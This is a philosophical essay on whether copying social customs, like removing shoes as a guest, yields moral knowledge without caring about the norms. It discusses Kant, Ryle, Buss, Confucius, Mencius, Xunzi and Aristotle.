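# Whether imitating social practices can give moral knowledge to someone unmoved by their norms

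## What is being asked: copying, motive and moral knowledge

Moral epistemology studies whether and how people can know right from wrong. One of its questions is whether people who behave well by copying others gain moral knowledge by doing so. Suppose a guest arrives at a host's flat, sees a row of shoes inside the door and takes off her own. In this household, as in many, taking off one's shoes shows respect for the people who live there. Does doing this give her any knowledge of respect, or of what she owes her host? Could she gain that knowledge if she never cared about respect? Versions of these questions arise in Aristotle's ethics, in research on small children, in disputes about moral advice and in studies of psychopathy. They also arise for language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

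Taking off shoes at the door is a social practice, a shared way of acting that its participants hold one another to. Its norm is the standard by which they count conduct as correct or incorrect. Nobody needs to have put the norm into words. Richardson (2015), in *Visit of Rebecca Kukla and Mark Lance to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, reports the two philosophers' example of villagers who sit together shelling peas. A villager who does it badly hears something like "No, do it like this", and that is enough to hold him to a standard that no one has stated. A host who looks down at a guest's boots holds the guest to a standard in much the same way.

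### Three motives for one act

The guest may take off her shoes because others do. She sees the row of shoes and adds her pair, as she might join a queue. She usually copies the others because she wants to fit in or avoid a fuss, but sometimes only out of habit.

She may instead take them off because she sees doing so as respectful. That doesn't explain why she wants to do the respectful thing. Perhaps the host is also her landlord and she would like him to think well of her.

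Or she may take them off because she values respect for its own sake. Her host's standing in his own home matters to her, and would matter even if he could not reward her. She is moved by the norm only in this case, meaning that she treats what the norm protects as mattering in itself, both in feeling and in action.

Someone watching from the hallway sees the same act whatever the motive, but the different motives lead people to act differently when circumstances change.

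The classic statement of the point comes from Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. He describes a merchant who keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that a child buys as cheaply as anybody else. Kant denies that this honest service is reason to think the merchant acts from honesty, because where trade is brisk his own advantage requires a fair price. The merchant acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Kant describes only this one merchant, and later philosophers tend to add a second for comparison. Velleman compares two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one to attract customers and the other only because it is his duty, though he would prefer to shortchange them.

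Kant was asking which actions have moral worth, not what the shopkeepers know. The self-interested merchant may know that overcharging a child is wrong. So the example shows that conduct does not reveal motive, but leaves open whether motive affects knowledge.

A few paragraphs later, Kant imagines a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them out of duty. This man lacks sympathy, but he is still moved by respect for the moral law, which Kant thought was itself a feeling, produced by reason. A person unmoved by a norm must be colder than this man, since neither sympathy nor duty moves her to follow it.

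### Imitation and emulation

Imitating someone means reproducing what they do, whether or not one grasps or shares the reason for it. Emulating someone means copying them in order to become like them in what one admires, including their reasons. The difference matters to people who want to teach character through role models. In *Emulation and the use of role models in moral education* (2006), Kristjánsson drew on Aristotle's notion of emulation to correct what he saw as faults in that kind of teaching. In *Entangled phronesis and the four causes of emulation*, Henderson (2023) treats emulation as the whole process by which a learner takes on virtuous emotions and actions from a model. For example, a guest who emulates her host wants to become considerate like him, and taking off her shoes is a small part of doing so.

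Someone unmoved by respect cannot emulate a respectful host in this sense, because she finds nothing to admire in the host's respectfulness. She can only imitate, though she can do so attentively. *Blurring the Lines between Imitation and Emulation in Moral Development* draws on two autobiographical novels by the French writer Édouard Louis. Their main character, Eddy, adopts the behaviour of friends and teachers to pursue his own goals, without sharing their virtuous motives. The article calls this "deliberate imitation" and suggests that it may be a transitional phase towards something better. Two novels cannot show how often that transition happens, but they make it easy to picture a person who copies good conduct attentively and for a purpose while sharing none of the reasons behind it.

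### Four things "moral knowledge" may mean

The plainest kind of moral knowledge is knowing that an act is right, as when the guest knows that she ought to take off her shoes. *Moral Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a working definition of roughly justified true moral belief. She must believe that she ought to do it, the belief must be true, and she must have adequate grounds for it. This definition does not mention motive. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), a survey of the debate about taking moral claims on another person's word, allows for someone who "just sees" that helping the needy is right but does not care all that much. If someone could see this without caring at all, then a person unmoved by the norms could have this kind of knowledge.

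Knowing how to act rightly is a different thing. Hills's example is knowing how to be kind and not patronising, which few people could learn from an explanation. The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who gave the distinction between knowing how and knowing that its modern form, came to it partly through ethics, as Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, shows. In a paper of 1940 Ryle separated "academic" from "operative" knowledge of a moral rule and gave tests for each:

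- A person knows the rule academically if she states it readily and at the right moments, and says other things that presuppose it.
- A person knows it operatively if she acts on it regularly and without hesitation, and if she feels guilty and resolves to do better when she fails.

Ryle placed a third state between the two, respect for the rule, in which a person is eager to persuade others to keep it. He counted only operative knowledge as knowing the rule properly. His own example was close to the guest's case. He said that a man shows whether he knows the rules of etiquette by his manners at parties rather than by his ability to quote the etiquette book.

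With practice, an unmoved guest could pass the test of regular conduct, but she would fail the test of guilt, so she could not have operative knowledge in Ryle's full sense. She might still have moral know-how, if that is just the ability to act rightly across varied situations, whether or not one can state the reasons. How far she could get without caring is partly an empirical question.

Understanding why an act is right requires more than either. Hills analyses it as a set of abilities. A guest who understands why she should take off her shoes can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion. She can also do both in a similar but not identical case, such as whether to sit in the grandfather's chair. Like know-how, these abilities come through practice and hardly ever from being told.

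None of the abilities on Hills's list is an ability to care, so a clever and indifferent person could presumably acquire them all. In reply to Hills, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that her list cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025) makes a related claim, that people who suffer a wrong gain a distinctive understanding of its wrongness. The unmoved guest may lack this understanding. Even if strangers have tramped across her own carpet many times, it is doubtful that she had the relevant experience if she never minded it as a slight.

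A person may also appreciate the value of what they do. By 1958 Ryle had come to think that learning the difference between right and wrong includes "an inculcated caring, a habit of taking certain sorts of things seriously", which makes it different from acquiring information or a technique. *‘An Inculcated Caring’* (2022) takes its title from this passage. A tennis coach may teach a pupil the strokes without teaching her to love the game, and she can still play. Ryle thought that moral knowledge cannot be separated from caring in this way. His evidence was that people forget dates and grow rusty in Latin, but it sounds ridiculous to say that someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong. On his view, someone who stops caring about that difference has changed as a person, and has not merely lost information or a skill.

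The argument is weaker than it first looks. Dougherty relays an objection from the philosopher Sarah McGrath that if caring is only one part of moral knowledge, it is unclear why a person could not forget the other part. Ryle also wavered. In 1972, in his last paper on the subject, he concluded that virtue does not fit well under the label "knowledge", because the learning ends in being a certain sort of person and only derivatively in knowing anything. The unmoved guest lacks appreciation by definition on either view, but the later Ryle questions whether this is a gap in her knowledge.

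### From a copied deed to knowledge

Suppose the guest at first only performs the act. To gain moral knowledge, she has to come to believe "this is done here", then "this ought to be done", and then "it ought to be done because it shows respect", and she can fail at any of these steps.

She may not even form the belief about what people do. Deane and Higgins (2024), writing on the use of exemplars in education, cite cognitive research suggesting that humans cannot help mirroring the models around them. A guest who slips off her shoes along with everyone else while talking on the phone has copied the act but may have formed no belief about it, and knowledge requires belief. Kukla and Lance make a similar point with their "super squirrels", which Richardson describes as imaginary animals that have speech and gather nuts in very sophisticated ways but never make claims about the world. Kukla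 and Lance deny that such animals take part in any practice of knowing, however well they cope.

She may also form a mistaken belief about the custom, because one row of shoes could reflect a rule for everybody, a rule for visitors or a rule for wet days.

The step to "this ought to be done" is harder, because the belief she starts from only describes a household, and an anthropologist could record the same fact without approving or disapproving. Some relativists try to close this gap by making moral knowledge relative to a culture. On their view, a person who holds that women must veil their faces in public knows what her culture accepts, and a foreigner who denies it knows what his own accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this defense of moral knowledge, using G. E. Moore's argument that the two would then be talking about different things and so would not be disagreeing,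 although they plainly are.

Correction gives the guest somewhat better evidence than the row of shoes. When someone says "No, do it like this", she learns that people here demand the act of one another and do not just happen to perform it. But people also demand things that morality does not require, and learners are quick to take a demand for a moral truth. In experiments by Rottman (2017), children who heard morally relevant testimony against entirely unfamiliar and seemingly harmless actions quickly came to moralise them, and continued to do so.

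Moral language can also be hollow. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a criminal who regrets nothing but sounds contrite in court and admits to having done "wrong", because he wants the judge to go easy on him. Similarly, when the guest thinks "I ought to take off my shoes", she may mean only that these people will require it of her.

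At the last step she can attach the wrong reason to the practice, for instance that the host has just had the floor done. Or she can use the right word without understanding it. She says "respect" because her host said it, and cannot tell whether respect also requires her to keep her voice down while his mother is asleep. Testing her for the abilities with similar cases that Hills describes would show this lack of understanding.

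Kant would have thought much of this climb unnecessary. He held that ordinary human reason already possesses the principle of duty, and that a person can find out whether an act is permissible just by asking whether she could will that everyone act on her maxim. Even if he was right, such reasoning would not tell the guest that shoes matter in this flat and hats don't. She depends on other people for that, and copying them is one of the ordinary ways to find out.

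### A true belief that falls short of knowledge

Even if the guest reaches the highest level and everything she believes is true, she may still not know it, because true belief is not enough for knowledge. Copying leaves two obvious gaps between them.

One problem is that the model may be unreliable. Suppose the host insists that guests go barefoot in the hall and, just as firmly, that his cleaner use the back stairs. The guest copies both rules and concludes that respect requires both. She is right about the shoes, but the same method led her just as easily to a false belief about the stairs.

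It is unclear how much this should worry a learner. Hills grants that there are no accredited moral experts and that people disagree widely about ethics, but points out that someone seeking moral advice only needs an adviser with the experience and judgement to be right about the matter at hand, not about everything. The same applies to choosing a model to imitate. However, a model gives the learner less than an adviser does, because an adviser asserts something. A guest who sees her host take off his shoes has to supply the claim herself.

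Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, suggests that people who receive false moral testimony always have contrary evidence that keeps it from justifying the false belief, though she calls this proposal speculative. If the same is true of copying, the guest already had reason to doubt the rule about the back stairs, perhaps because she saw the cleaner's face. But a guest unmoved by such slights might give the cleaner's expression no weight, and she would then have one fewer check against copying a bad example than other copiers.

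The guest's belief may also be true only by luck. She may have copied the one visitor in the hallway who was taking off his shoes because his feet were wet. She correctly concludes that respect calls for taking off her shoes, but the visitor she copied wasn't doing it out of respect.

### Internalism and externalism

All this assumes that someone unmoved can believe "this ought to be done", which philosophers dispute. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is, at least if rational, motivated to some degree against it, though stronger desires may outweigh that motive. Motivational externalists deny that this connection is necessary, so they think a rational person could sincerely judge an act wrong and remain wholly indifferent. They say that when moral judgements do move people, they do so together with a desire, such as the desire to be moral.

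The arguments are largely about whether someone could make moral judgments and be unmoved by them, and people with psychopathy are the examples most often proposed. If internalism is true, a rational guest who is entirely unmoved by respect uses "ought" only in an inverted-commas sense, and she knows only what people here do and demand. If externalism is true, her indifference doesn't prevent her from holding the moral belief, and whether she has moral knowledge depends on how she acquired that belief.

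## A guest who learns the customs of respect

When a guest takes off her shoes at the door, the act does nothing in itself for anyone's dignity. If she wiped her boots well instead, the floor would be almost as clean, and in some countries her host would find it odd if she walked around in her socks. So before asking what she learns from the custom, it helps to see how such an act can express respect.

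### How a custom expresses respect

In *Appearing Respectful*, the philosopher Sarah Buss (1999) argues that good manners have a moral function that nothing else could serve. She takes a person's dignity to be a value he has because of what he is, whatever he has done. Other people acknowledge it indirectly when they let his interests limit what they do, as a guest does when she doesn't steal his silver or make noise after midnight. They acknowledge it directly when they let him know that he is worth the trouble, and Buss thinks that courtesy is the only way to do this. Even telling him outright would be a form of courtesy, since people who said "Pass the salt, you are worthy of respect" would, she points out, just be polite in an unusual way.

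Buss admits that she cannot prove that respect requires direct acknowledgment, and she relies on a thought experiment. In an imaginary community, everyone obeys Kant's moral law and nobody fears that anyone will break it. A man there tries to talk to his neighbour, who gazes into the middle distance and inspects her fingernails. The neighbour hasn't thwarted any of his plans, but Buss thinks she has failed to treat him with respect, because she has implied that his feelings don't matter. A critic could answer that the man has an interest in not being snubbed, so the neighbour has disrespected him in the ordinary, indirect way, by failing to accommodate his interests. That may be right, but courtesy would still be part of respect.

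To explain the role of convention, Buss uses David Hume's observation that a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest, to signify that he leaves the guest master of everything in it, while in other countries the host leaves last to show the same deference. Hume thought that people found such gestures immediately agreeable. Buss corrects him by pointing out that the guest enjoys the gesture only if he knows what it means, and that a Spaniard might well take offence in a country where the host leaves last. People can give almost any act such a meaning. A guest who copies the family's custom without knowing its meaning is therefore like someone repeating a polite phrase in a language she doesn't speak.

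Cheshire Calhoun's "The Virtue of Civility" (2000) distinguishes having respect from showing it. *Civility* (Love 2017), a critical study of her view, repeats her example of a man who walks carefully round his neighbour's lawn while calling out sarcastically that he won't step on the "precious grass". He respects the neighbour's wishes, at least to some extent, but he isn't civil. For Calhoun, civility means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness in a way the other person can understand. This requires signs that both people recognise, so she compares the norms of civility to a common language. A guest who wants to display respect must therefore learn what the local people count as respectful, which may differ from her own view. She can also be uncivil by accident, much as someone who speaks bad French can insult a listener without meaning to.

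The guest can learn what a custom means without caring about it, as an atheist can learn what a congregation means by kneeling. But Buss thinks that practising manners also teaches people how to regard one another. She draws on an essay by Cora Diamond, who argued that people build their notion of a human being from small rituals and prohibitions, such as holding funerals for one another and sitting down to dinner with other humans but not with other animals. A child who has to say please to people, but never to the dog, comes to take it for granted that people deserve consideration. If Buss and Diamond are right, a child can acquire a moral belief by copying others, without any argument and without first caring about anyone's dignity.

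But copying a bad code works just as well. Buss discusses the "code of the street", which the sociologist Elijah Anderson studied in American inner cities. Sanyika Shakur, a former gang member from Los Angeles, recalled that stepping on someone's shoe was punishable by death where he lived, because it showed disrespect. A boy who copies that code will think about respect constantly. He will also learn that a man has no worth unless others show him respect. Buss thinks this is the code's deepest mistake, since dignity doesn't depend on anyone recognising it.

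### The pull of "what's done"

In *Doing What's Done* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Dale Dorsey objects that people have reason to follow customs in many cases where respect for persons isn't at stake. He gives the example of a traveller who doesn't know the local custom for passing dishes and gets it wrong. Only a profoundly irrational host would doubt his own worth because of the mistake, yet it still seems important to learn the custom and follow it. Dorsey also imagines whooping after a solo by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins, who is grateful. The next night he whoops after a hard passage played by the pianist Glenn Gould, and the staff usher him out. He admired both musicians equally, and neither could have felt demeaned. Dorsey concludes that people have reason to do what's done simply because it is what's done, and that this reason doesn't depend on morality.

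Buss can answer some of this. She says at the outset that she is explaining courtesy, and she doesn't claim to account for every rule about forks. The traveller's mistake is innocent because he doesn't know the custom. If he knew it and couldn't be bothered to follow it, his host would have better grounds for taking it personally, which may be why learning the custom seems important. The concerts are a weaker example than they look. Dorsey has the same attitude on both nights, but on Buss's account courtesy depends on what an act means to the people present, and a shout means something different at a piano recital than in a jazz club. At the recital, it also spoils the piece for everyone else in the hall.

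Some of Dorsey's cases still hold. He thinks he has a reason to wear a costume to a fancy-dress ball, though he hates costumes, and this seems true even if the host wouldn't mind. *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* (2025) offers another way to keep such customs within morality. People hold many obligations jointly, such as allocating goods fairly, and on this theory someone who follows the local norm is doing her share. Its examples are tipping in America, queueing in England and taking off one's hat in an Italian church. The theory fits queueing better than it fits wearing a costume to a ball.

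The dispute affects what a guest can know. If Dorsey is right about a custom, it contains nothing moral to know, and a guest could learn all of it by copying, just as someone can fully understand when to clap without caring about pianists. But if Buss is right about the shoes, a guest who knows only that they come off at the door has missed the point of the custom.

### When circumstances change

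Three guests can each represent one of the three motives. Ann copies the others, Beth wants to seem respectful because the host is her landlord, and Clara values respect for its own sake.

Suppose the host sends them up to the flat alone while he parks the car. With nobody to copy or to make a fuss, Ann keeps her boots on, unless habit or the sight of the rack prompts her to take them off. Beth also keeps hers on if she is sure she won't leave prints. Clara takes hers off, but she isn't displaying anything, since nobody is there to see. Buss quotes the etiquette columnist Judith Martin (Miss Manners) as saying that in manners "the only recognized act is one that has been witnessed". Clara is sparing the host's carpet, which acknowledges him only indirectly. If the custom were to bow to the host on entering, she too might walk into the empty flat without bowing. An unobserved guest's conduct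 is therefore good evidence of her motive only when the custom benefits the absent person.

Suppose that the custom lapses. The host's children bring home friends who keep their trainers on, the host gives up, and within a year the shoe rack is gone. All three women now keep their shoes on: Ann because the others do, Beth because taking them off no longer earns her any credit, and Clara because the gesture no longer means anything to the host. They differ only around the host's mother, who is eighty and still winces at shoes indoors. Ann follows the majority, Beth decides by working out whether the mother has any say over the lease, and Clara takes her shoes off at the mother's door. Buss allows for conduct like Clara's when she says that a courteous person has to consider how the other will interpret her behaviour, and must sometimes break her own code to be polite.

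A custom can also humiliate someone. Suppose the host who sends his cleaner up the back stairs also expects guests to hand her their shoes without a word or a glance. Ann does so. Beth does too, because this counts as respectful in his house. Clara balks if she notices that the custom humiliates the cleaner.

Buss would say that the host's rule fails by manners' own standards. Her example is the code that Brahmins in India followed until recently towards people they regarded as untouchable. It required those people to call their own children "calves", and to refer to themselves as something like "your humble dog" when they addressed a Brahmin. Buss objects that the code instructed some people to treat others as having no dignity. She doesn't object to the ranks themselves, at least from the point of view of manners, since people of different rank can show one another regard. She leaves open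 whether a rule that only men hold doors, and only for women, has the same fault as the code.

Calhoun's account makes the case harder, because she ties civility to whatever norms a society has. She accepts that in an imperfect society a person may have to weigh successful communication against genuine respect. Love thinks this is a serious problem and gives the example of a guest, Mina, who lives under a dictator whom her neighbours practically worship. Visitors there show respect for a host by offering a blessing in the dictator's name, but Mina's family died in one of his purges. When her neighbours invite her to dinner, she turns away from the portrait by the door, bows to her hosts with a trembling smile and thanks them. On Calhoun's view she has failed to display respect. Love wants to allow her to explain herself and look for a sign of respect that she and her hosts can both accept.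 Calhoun seems right that the hosts may not have understood, but Mina does seem to have respected them, as Love says. She couldn't have found out how to respect them just by looking up the custom.

Clara's motive gives her a reason to stop when she sees the cleaner's face, but it doesn't guarantee that she will look. Many people who sincerely cared about respect grew up with humiliating codes and kept following them.

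Finally, suppose no custom covers the situation. At dinner the host's father, who has dementia, mistakes the guest for his dead sister and asks where she has been. The family freezes, so Ann has nobody to copy. Beth looks for the nearest rule and finds one against contradicting old people and another against lying. Clara doesn't want the old man to be frightened or made a fool of, so she at least knows what she is trying to do. She may still handle it badly, since wanting to spare him doesn't tell her what to say. A nurse who feels nothing for him by the end of a long shift might handle it much better.

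This last case tests understanding more than caring. *Why Manners Matter* (1997), a dissertation on the duty to be polite, distinguishes following rules of politeness from having ends such as putting people at ease. A guest who understands that end can improvise, whatever her motive for pursuing it. *Limited Conventions about Morals* (Ferreira 2017) uses the theory of conventions to reach a compatible result. Moral principles often permit several actions, and the best choice among them depends on what other people will do, so communities settle the matter by convention. Someone profoundly ignorant of the principles can therefore take part in a community's moral life by conforming. Ferreira still ranks mere conformity second-best, partly because people who don't know the principles extrapolate badly from the conventions.

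Ann knows what people do in this flat, and once someone has corrected her she also knows what they demand. Beth knows what counts as respectful here, which takes more attention because she has to keep up with what things mean to people. With some effort she could also learn why these things are respectful, and she might then pass Hills's tests for moral understanding, which involve giving explanations and judging new cases. But she has no reason to learn more than she needs for her landlord's good opinion, so she is unlikely to find out that the cleaner minds.

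Clara starts with no more knowledge than Beth, but she has a reason to watch people's faces even when she has nothing to gain by it, so over years of visits she will pick up evidence that the others miss. Beth could collect the same evidence if someone paid her to. These cases therefore give no reason to think that caring is itself part of moral knowledge, though they suggest why people who care would usually end up with more of it.

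### Caring about respect and caring about the host

If there were no landlord, and Beth wanted to do whatever counts as respectful only because it is respectful, she would seem much more like Clara. But Clara cares about the man himself, while Beth would care about him only because respectfulness requires it.

Michael Smith thought there was something wrong with people like this new Beth, and he based an argument for motivational internalism on that claim. Philosophers say that someone wants to do what is right *de dicto* if she wants to do whatever fits the description "right", and *de re* if she wants to do the things that are in fact right, such as helping a friend, whether or not she thinks of them as right.

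In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith starts from the fact that when a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation changes too. If a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the other party, she becomes inclined to vote for it. Internalists can say that the new judgement itself brings the new motivation. Externalists must explain the change by a desire she already had. Smith thinks only a *de dicto* desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is general enough to explain every such change. But good people care directly about honesty, fairness and their friends' wellbeing. Someone who cared about these things only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality. Smith concludes that externalists have a false picture of good people.

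Lillehammer (1997) rejects the argument. He denies that wanting to do what is right, under that description, is fetishism, and he denies that caring directly about the right things is always morally preferable. He also thinks that externalists can explain the change of motivation without making the *de dicto* desire basic. The second objection applies to a guest at dinner. She may lose her affection for her host during a tedious story, and it is no defect in her if she then stays civil because she ought to.

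Bosco (2025) also defends the desire to do whatever is right. Nobody calls a person a fetishist for wanting to do whatever is healthy, and a desire to do right can be what keeps someone acting rightly when they have other reasons not to.

One could also say that good people have both desires, so that Clara is fond of her host and also wants to do right by him. Zhang (2021) disagrees, siding with Smith and arguing that even someone moved only partly by the *de dicto* desire is a moral fetishist. That seems too strict, because it would count the bored guest as a fetishist, along with anyone abroad for the first time. A guest who cares about a foreign host doesn't yet know what will please or offend him, so she has to want, for his sake, to do whatever counts as respectful there.

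*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* suggests that the two Latin labels don't cover every possibility. It borrows from the linguist Janet Fodor a third reading of such phrases, on which a person can want something non-specific. For example, a guest might want to do her host a kindness without having a particular act in mind or thinking of it as "right".

Philosophers have since applied Smith's charge to another dispute, over what makes an action praiseworthy. *What is moral fetishism?* describes how critics use it against Kant's view that an act deserves praise when someone does it because it is right, and examines what the supposed fetish is. The answer may matter less for the guest's knowledge than for her character. Beth's desire makes her dependent on other people's idea of respect, and if they teach her that respect requires ignoring the cleaner, her motive gives her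 no reason to object. But she will listen if someone tells her that she has been disrespectful. Clara, who feels only warmth towards her host, may go on hugging a man who hates being touched.

### The village worthy

Confucius and his followers paid more attention to this subject than almost any European philosopher. Their word for it, *li*, usually translated as "ritual", covered sacrifices and funerals as well as how to greet a guest. The *Analects*, a collection of sayings and conversations that his followers compiled after his death in 479 BCE, several times discusses people who perform a ritual correctly but lack the attitude it is meant to express.

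In *Analects* 2.7 a disciple asks about filial piety, and Confucius answers that people nowadays take it to mean feeding their parents. But people also feed their dogs and horses, he says, and he sees no difference between the two if there is no reverence. In the next passage he says that the difficult part is the look on one's face. A son who serves the food well but resents doing it has done only what he could also do for an animal. In 17.11 Confucius asks whether people who talk about ritual mean no more than jade and silk, the gifts people presented on ceremonial occasions, and whether those who talk about music mean no more than bells and drums.

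Confucius cared about ritual form, but he accepted changes that made no difference to the reverence. According to *Analects* 9.3, ritual required a linen cap, but people had begun to wear silk because it was cheaper, and he did the same. Ritual also required bowing before climbing the steps to the hall, but people had begun to bow at the top. He thought this arrogant and kept bowing at the bottom, against the majority. Ann would have changed both habits.

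In *Analects* 17.13, Confucius calls the "village worthy" the thief of virtue. Mencius, the most influential of his later followers, lived in the fourth century BCE and explains the remark in *Mencius* 7B37. Mencius's student Wan Zhang is puzzled, because everyone in the village thinks this man good and he behaves like a good man wherever he goes. Mencius agrees that a critic could find nothing to hold against him. The man follows current custom and fits in with a corrupt age. He seems loyal and trustworthy at home and honest in his dealings. Everyone likes him, and he believes he is right. Yet nobody could set out with him on the way of Yao and Shun, the legendary sage kings.

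Mencius ranks two kinds of people who fail openly above the village worthy. The "wild" talk grandly about the ancients but don't live up to what they say. The "fastidious" have no great ambitions but refuse to do anything impure. When Confucius could not find people who kept to the middle way, he was willing to work with both. He said the village worthy was the only man he did not regret seeing pass his gate without coming in.

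Part of the reason is that people mistake the village worthy for a good man. Mencius has Confucius say that he hates whatever looks like the real thing and isn't, and the first example is a weed that people confuse with young grain. A farmer who mistakes a field of weeds for a crop doesn't know that he has to sow again, as he would if the field were bare. Likewise, villagers who wouldn't learn virtue from an obvious braggart all copy the worthy and acquire a false idea of what virtue is, so he is a problem for their moral knowledge as well as his own. In *Analects* 13.24, Confucius accordingly declines to trust a man just because the whole village likes him, and says he would prefer one whom the good villagers like and the bad ones dislike.

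The other reason is that the village worthy has no occasion to improve, because everyone approves of him, including himself. The braggart can see that he doesn't live up to his talk, or other people can point it out to him.

This criticism doesn't fully apply to every unmoved guest. The village worthy perfectly copies the customs of a corrupt place, and a humiliating custom would presumably expose him, because he would follow it. He also believes he is virtuous. A guest who knows she is only going through the motions has at least avoided that mistake, although her host may still see her as a model of virtue.

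### Xunzi and Olberding on going through the motions

Xunzi, the third great Confucian of the classical period, wrote in the third century BCE and put far more trust in practice. He held that human nature is bad, meaning that people who simply follow their inclinations end up fighting over things, and that goodness comes from deliberate effort. He compared people to crooked wood, which a carpenter must steam and press straight, and thought that teachers and ritual straighten people in the same way. In his chapter on self-cultivation, the learner does as ritual prescribes until his feelings are at ease in it, and says what his teacher says until he understands as his teacher does. Taken literally, this means that the learner comes to care and understand by imitating.

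Xunzi's discussion of mourning shows how this is supposed to work. Some people would forget by evening a parent who died that morning, while others would grieve without end. Ritual requires both to mourn into a third year, with coarse clothes and plain food at first and a gradual return to ordinary life. The first group must behave as mourners long enough for the loss to sink in, and the second must stop at a set point. Xunzi says that ritual trims what is too long and stretches what is too short. He thinks people nourish their feelings this way, through the forms that express them.

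In *Analects* 17.21, a disciple called Zai Wo complains that the mourning period is too long and that one year would be enough. Confucius asks whether he would be at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead, but calls him inhumane once he has left. Confucius doesn't suggest that Zai Wo complete the mourning anyway and see whether the grief comes, as Xunzi probably would have.

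Amy Olberding has brought this side of Confucianism into present-day ethics in her article "Etiquette: A Confucian Contribution to Moral Philosophy" (2016) and her book *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019). She argues that small daily exchanges shape people's moral attitudes, and that the Confucians used etiquette to train those attitudes. The learner acquires habits of feeling, gets better at noticing how other people are, and learns to control her facial expressions and body language. *Civility and Disappointment*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a less ambitious view of manners in much of European history, where civility kept people who had to share things from fighting over them. An indifferent guest can practice that kind of civility for a lifetime, but if Olberding is right, practicing it may lead her to care.

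Mencius and Xunzi conflict less than they seem to. Xunzi never says that form without feeling is enough, and he describes ritual at its fullest as complete in both. His learner is still trying to become good, whereas Mencius's village worthy thinks he already is. Someone could consistently admire the learner and distrust the village worthy, even if the two behaved identically at dinner.

Mencius and Xunzi do disagree about what happens to a person who keeps up the outward form for years. Mencius worries that she will win so much approval that she never looks any further. Xunzi expects the feeling of respect to grow. Both surely happen to some people, but we can't tell from the ancient texts how often. Xunzi's emphasis on teachers may help here, because a teacher can tell the learner that she still has more to learn, which the admiring villagers won't do.

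It is also unclear how far Xunzi's optimism extends to someone who feels nothing at all. He says that deliberate effort would have nothing to work on without the raw material of human nature, and his chapter on ritual observes that even birds and beasts that have lost a mate will come back to the place and cry. The philosopher David Wong draws on such passages to argue that, for Xunzi, ritual works on feelings people already have. On that reading, the custom of the shoes could make a guest who is careless about her host more considerate if she has at some time loved or missed somebody, but it might do nothing for a guest who never has.

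## Aristotle's learner, who does just acts before being just

Roughly a century before Xunzi, Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, also made practice the way to become good. He says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Nobody is just by nature, but people are naturally able to become just. A stone, by contrast, can't learn to move upwards, even if someone throws it up ten thousand times. Aristotle calls this process of becoming just habituation, which means acquiring a character by repeatedly doing the acts that belong to it.

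People also become bad lyre players by playing the lyre, which is why a learner needs a teacher. Suppose a father tells his son Leo to give his sister half of the cake, and Leo does. He has done a just thing, but he did it because his father told him to, and he would rather have had the whole cake.

### A sentence written correctly by chance

In Book II, chapter 4, Aristotle raises a puzzle about people like Leo. If they do just acts, it seems they must already be just, as someone who writes grammatically must be a grammarian. It is then hard to see how anyone could become just by doing just acts.

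Aristotle replies that this isn't true even of grammar. A person can write something correct by chance or at someone else's suggestion, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar. A schoolboy who copies a perfect Latin sentence from the board may not know a word of Latin. Similarly, the guest who adds her shoes to the row by the door may do the right thing without knowing why it is right.

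Virtue also differs from grammar. Whether a sentence is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, but someone can do a just act without doing it justly. To do it justly, Aristotle says, he must have knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle adds that knowledge counts for little or nothing towards having a virtue, while the other conditions count for everything and come from doing just acts often. He is thinking of people who would rather discuss virtue than practise it, and he compares them to patients who listen attentively to the doctor and do none of what he orders.

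Most scholars take Aristotle's puzzle to be how a learner can do just acts at all, if only just people do them. Margaret Hampson, in *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021), thinks he is instead answering someone who believes that being just is nothing more than doing just acts. On that view, Leo would be just as soon as he handed over the first slice, and would not need to practise. Her reading fits the wording well, because the objector says that people who do just acts are already just.

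On either reading, the chapter seems to allow that someone who copies good conduct without caring about it might have knowledge. She fails to choose the act for its own sake, and her character isn't settled, but Aristotle lists knowledge separately. How much she might know depends on what he means by knowledge. Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, takes it to include both the ability to tell which acts are virtuous in a given situation and an understanding of why they are. The commentators disagree about whether a learner can get even the ability to tell which acts are virtuous without coming to like just acts.

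### "The that" and "the because"

Aristotle says in Book I that students of ethics have to start from "the that", and that they don't also need "the because" if "the that" is clear enough to them. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains the two phrases as the difference between knowing or believing that something is so and understanding why. Leo has "the that" if he knows that giving his sister half is just, and "the because" if he understands why, well enough to work out for himself what to do on other occasions.

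Aristotle illustrates the difference with lines by the poet Hesiod, who says that the best man knows everything for himself, that a man who takes good advice to heart is good too, and that a man who does neither is no good. Burnyeat thinks that Aristotle meant his lectures for people who had taken good advice to heart, and that he hoped to give them the reasons behind it.

Such people's knowledge is mostly about particular acts, because Aristotle didn't think anyone could reduce justice to rules. Giving Leo and his sister half a cake each is usually fair, but perhaps not if she has already eaten one of her own. From many cases like this, a child has to pick up a general attitude that he couldn't write down as a rule.

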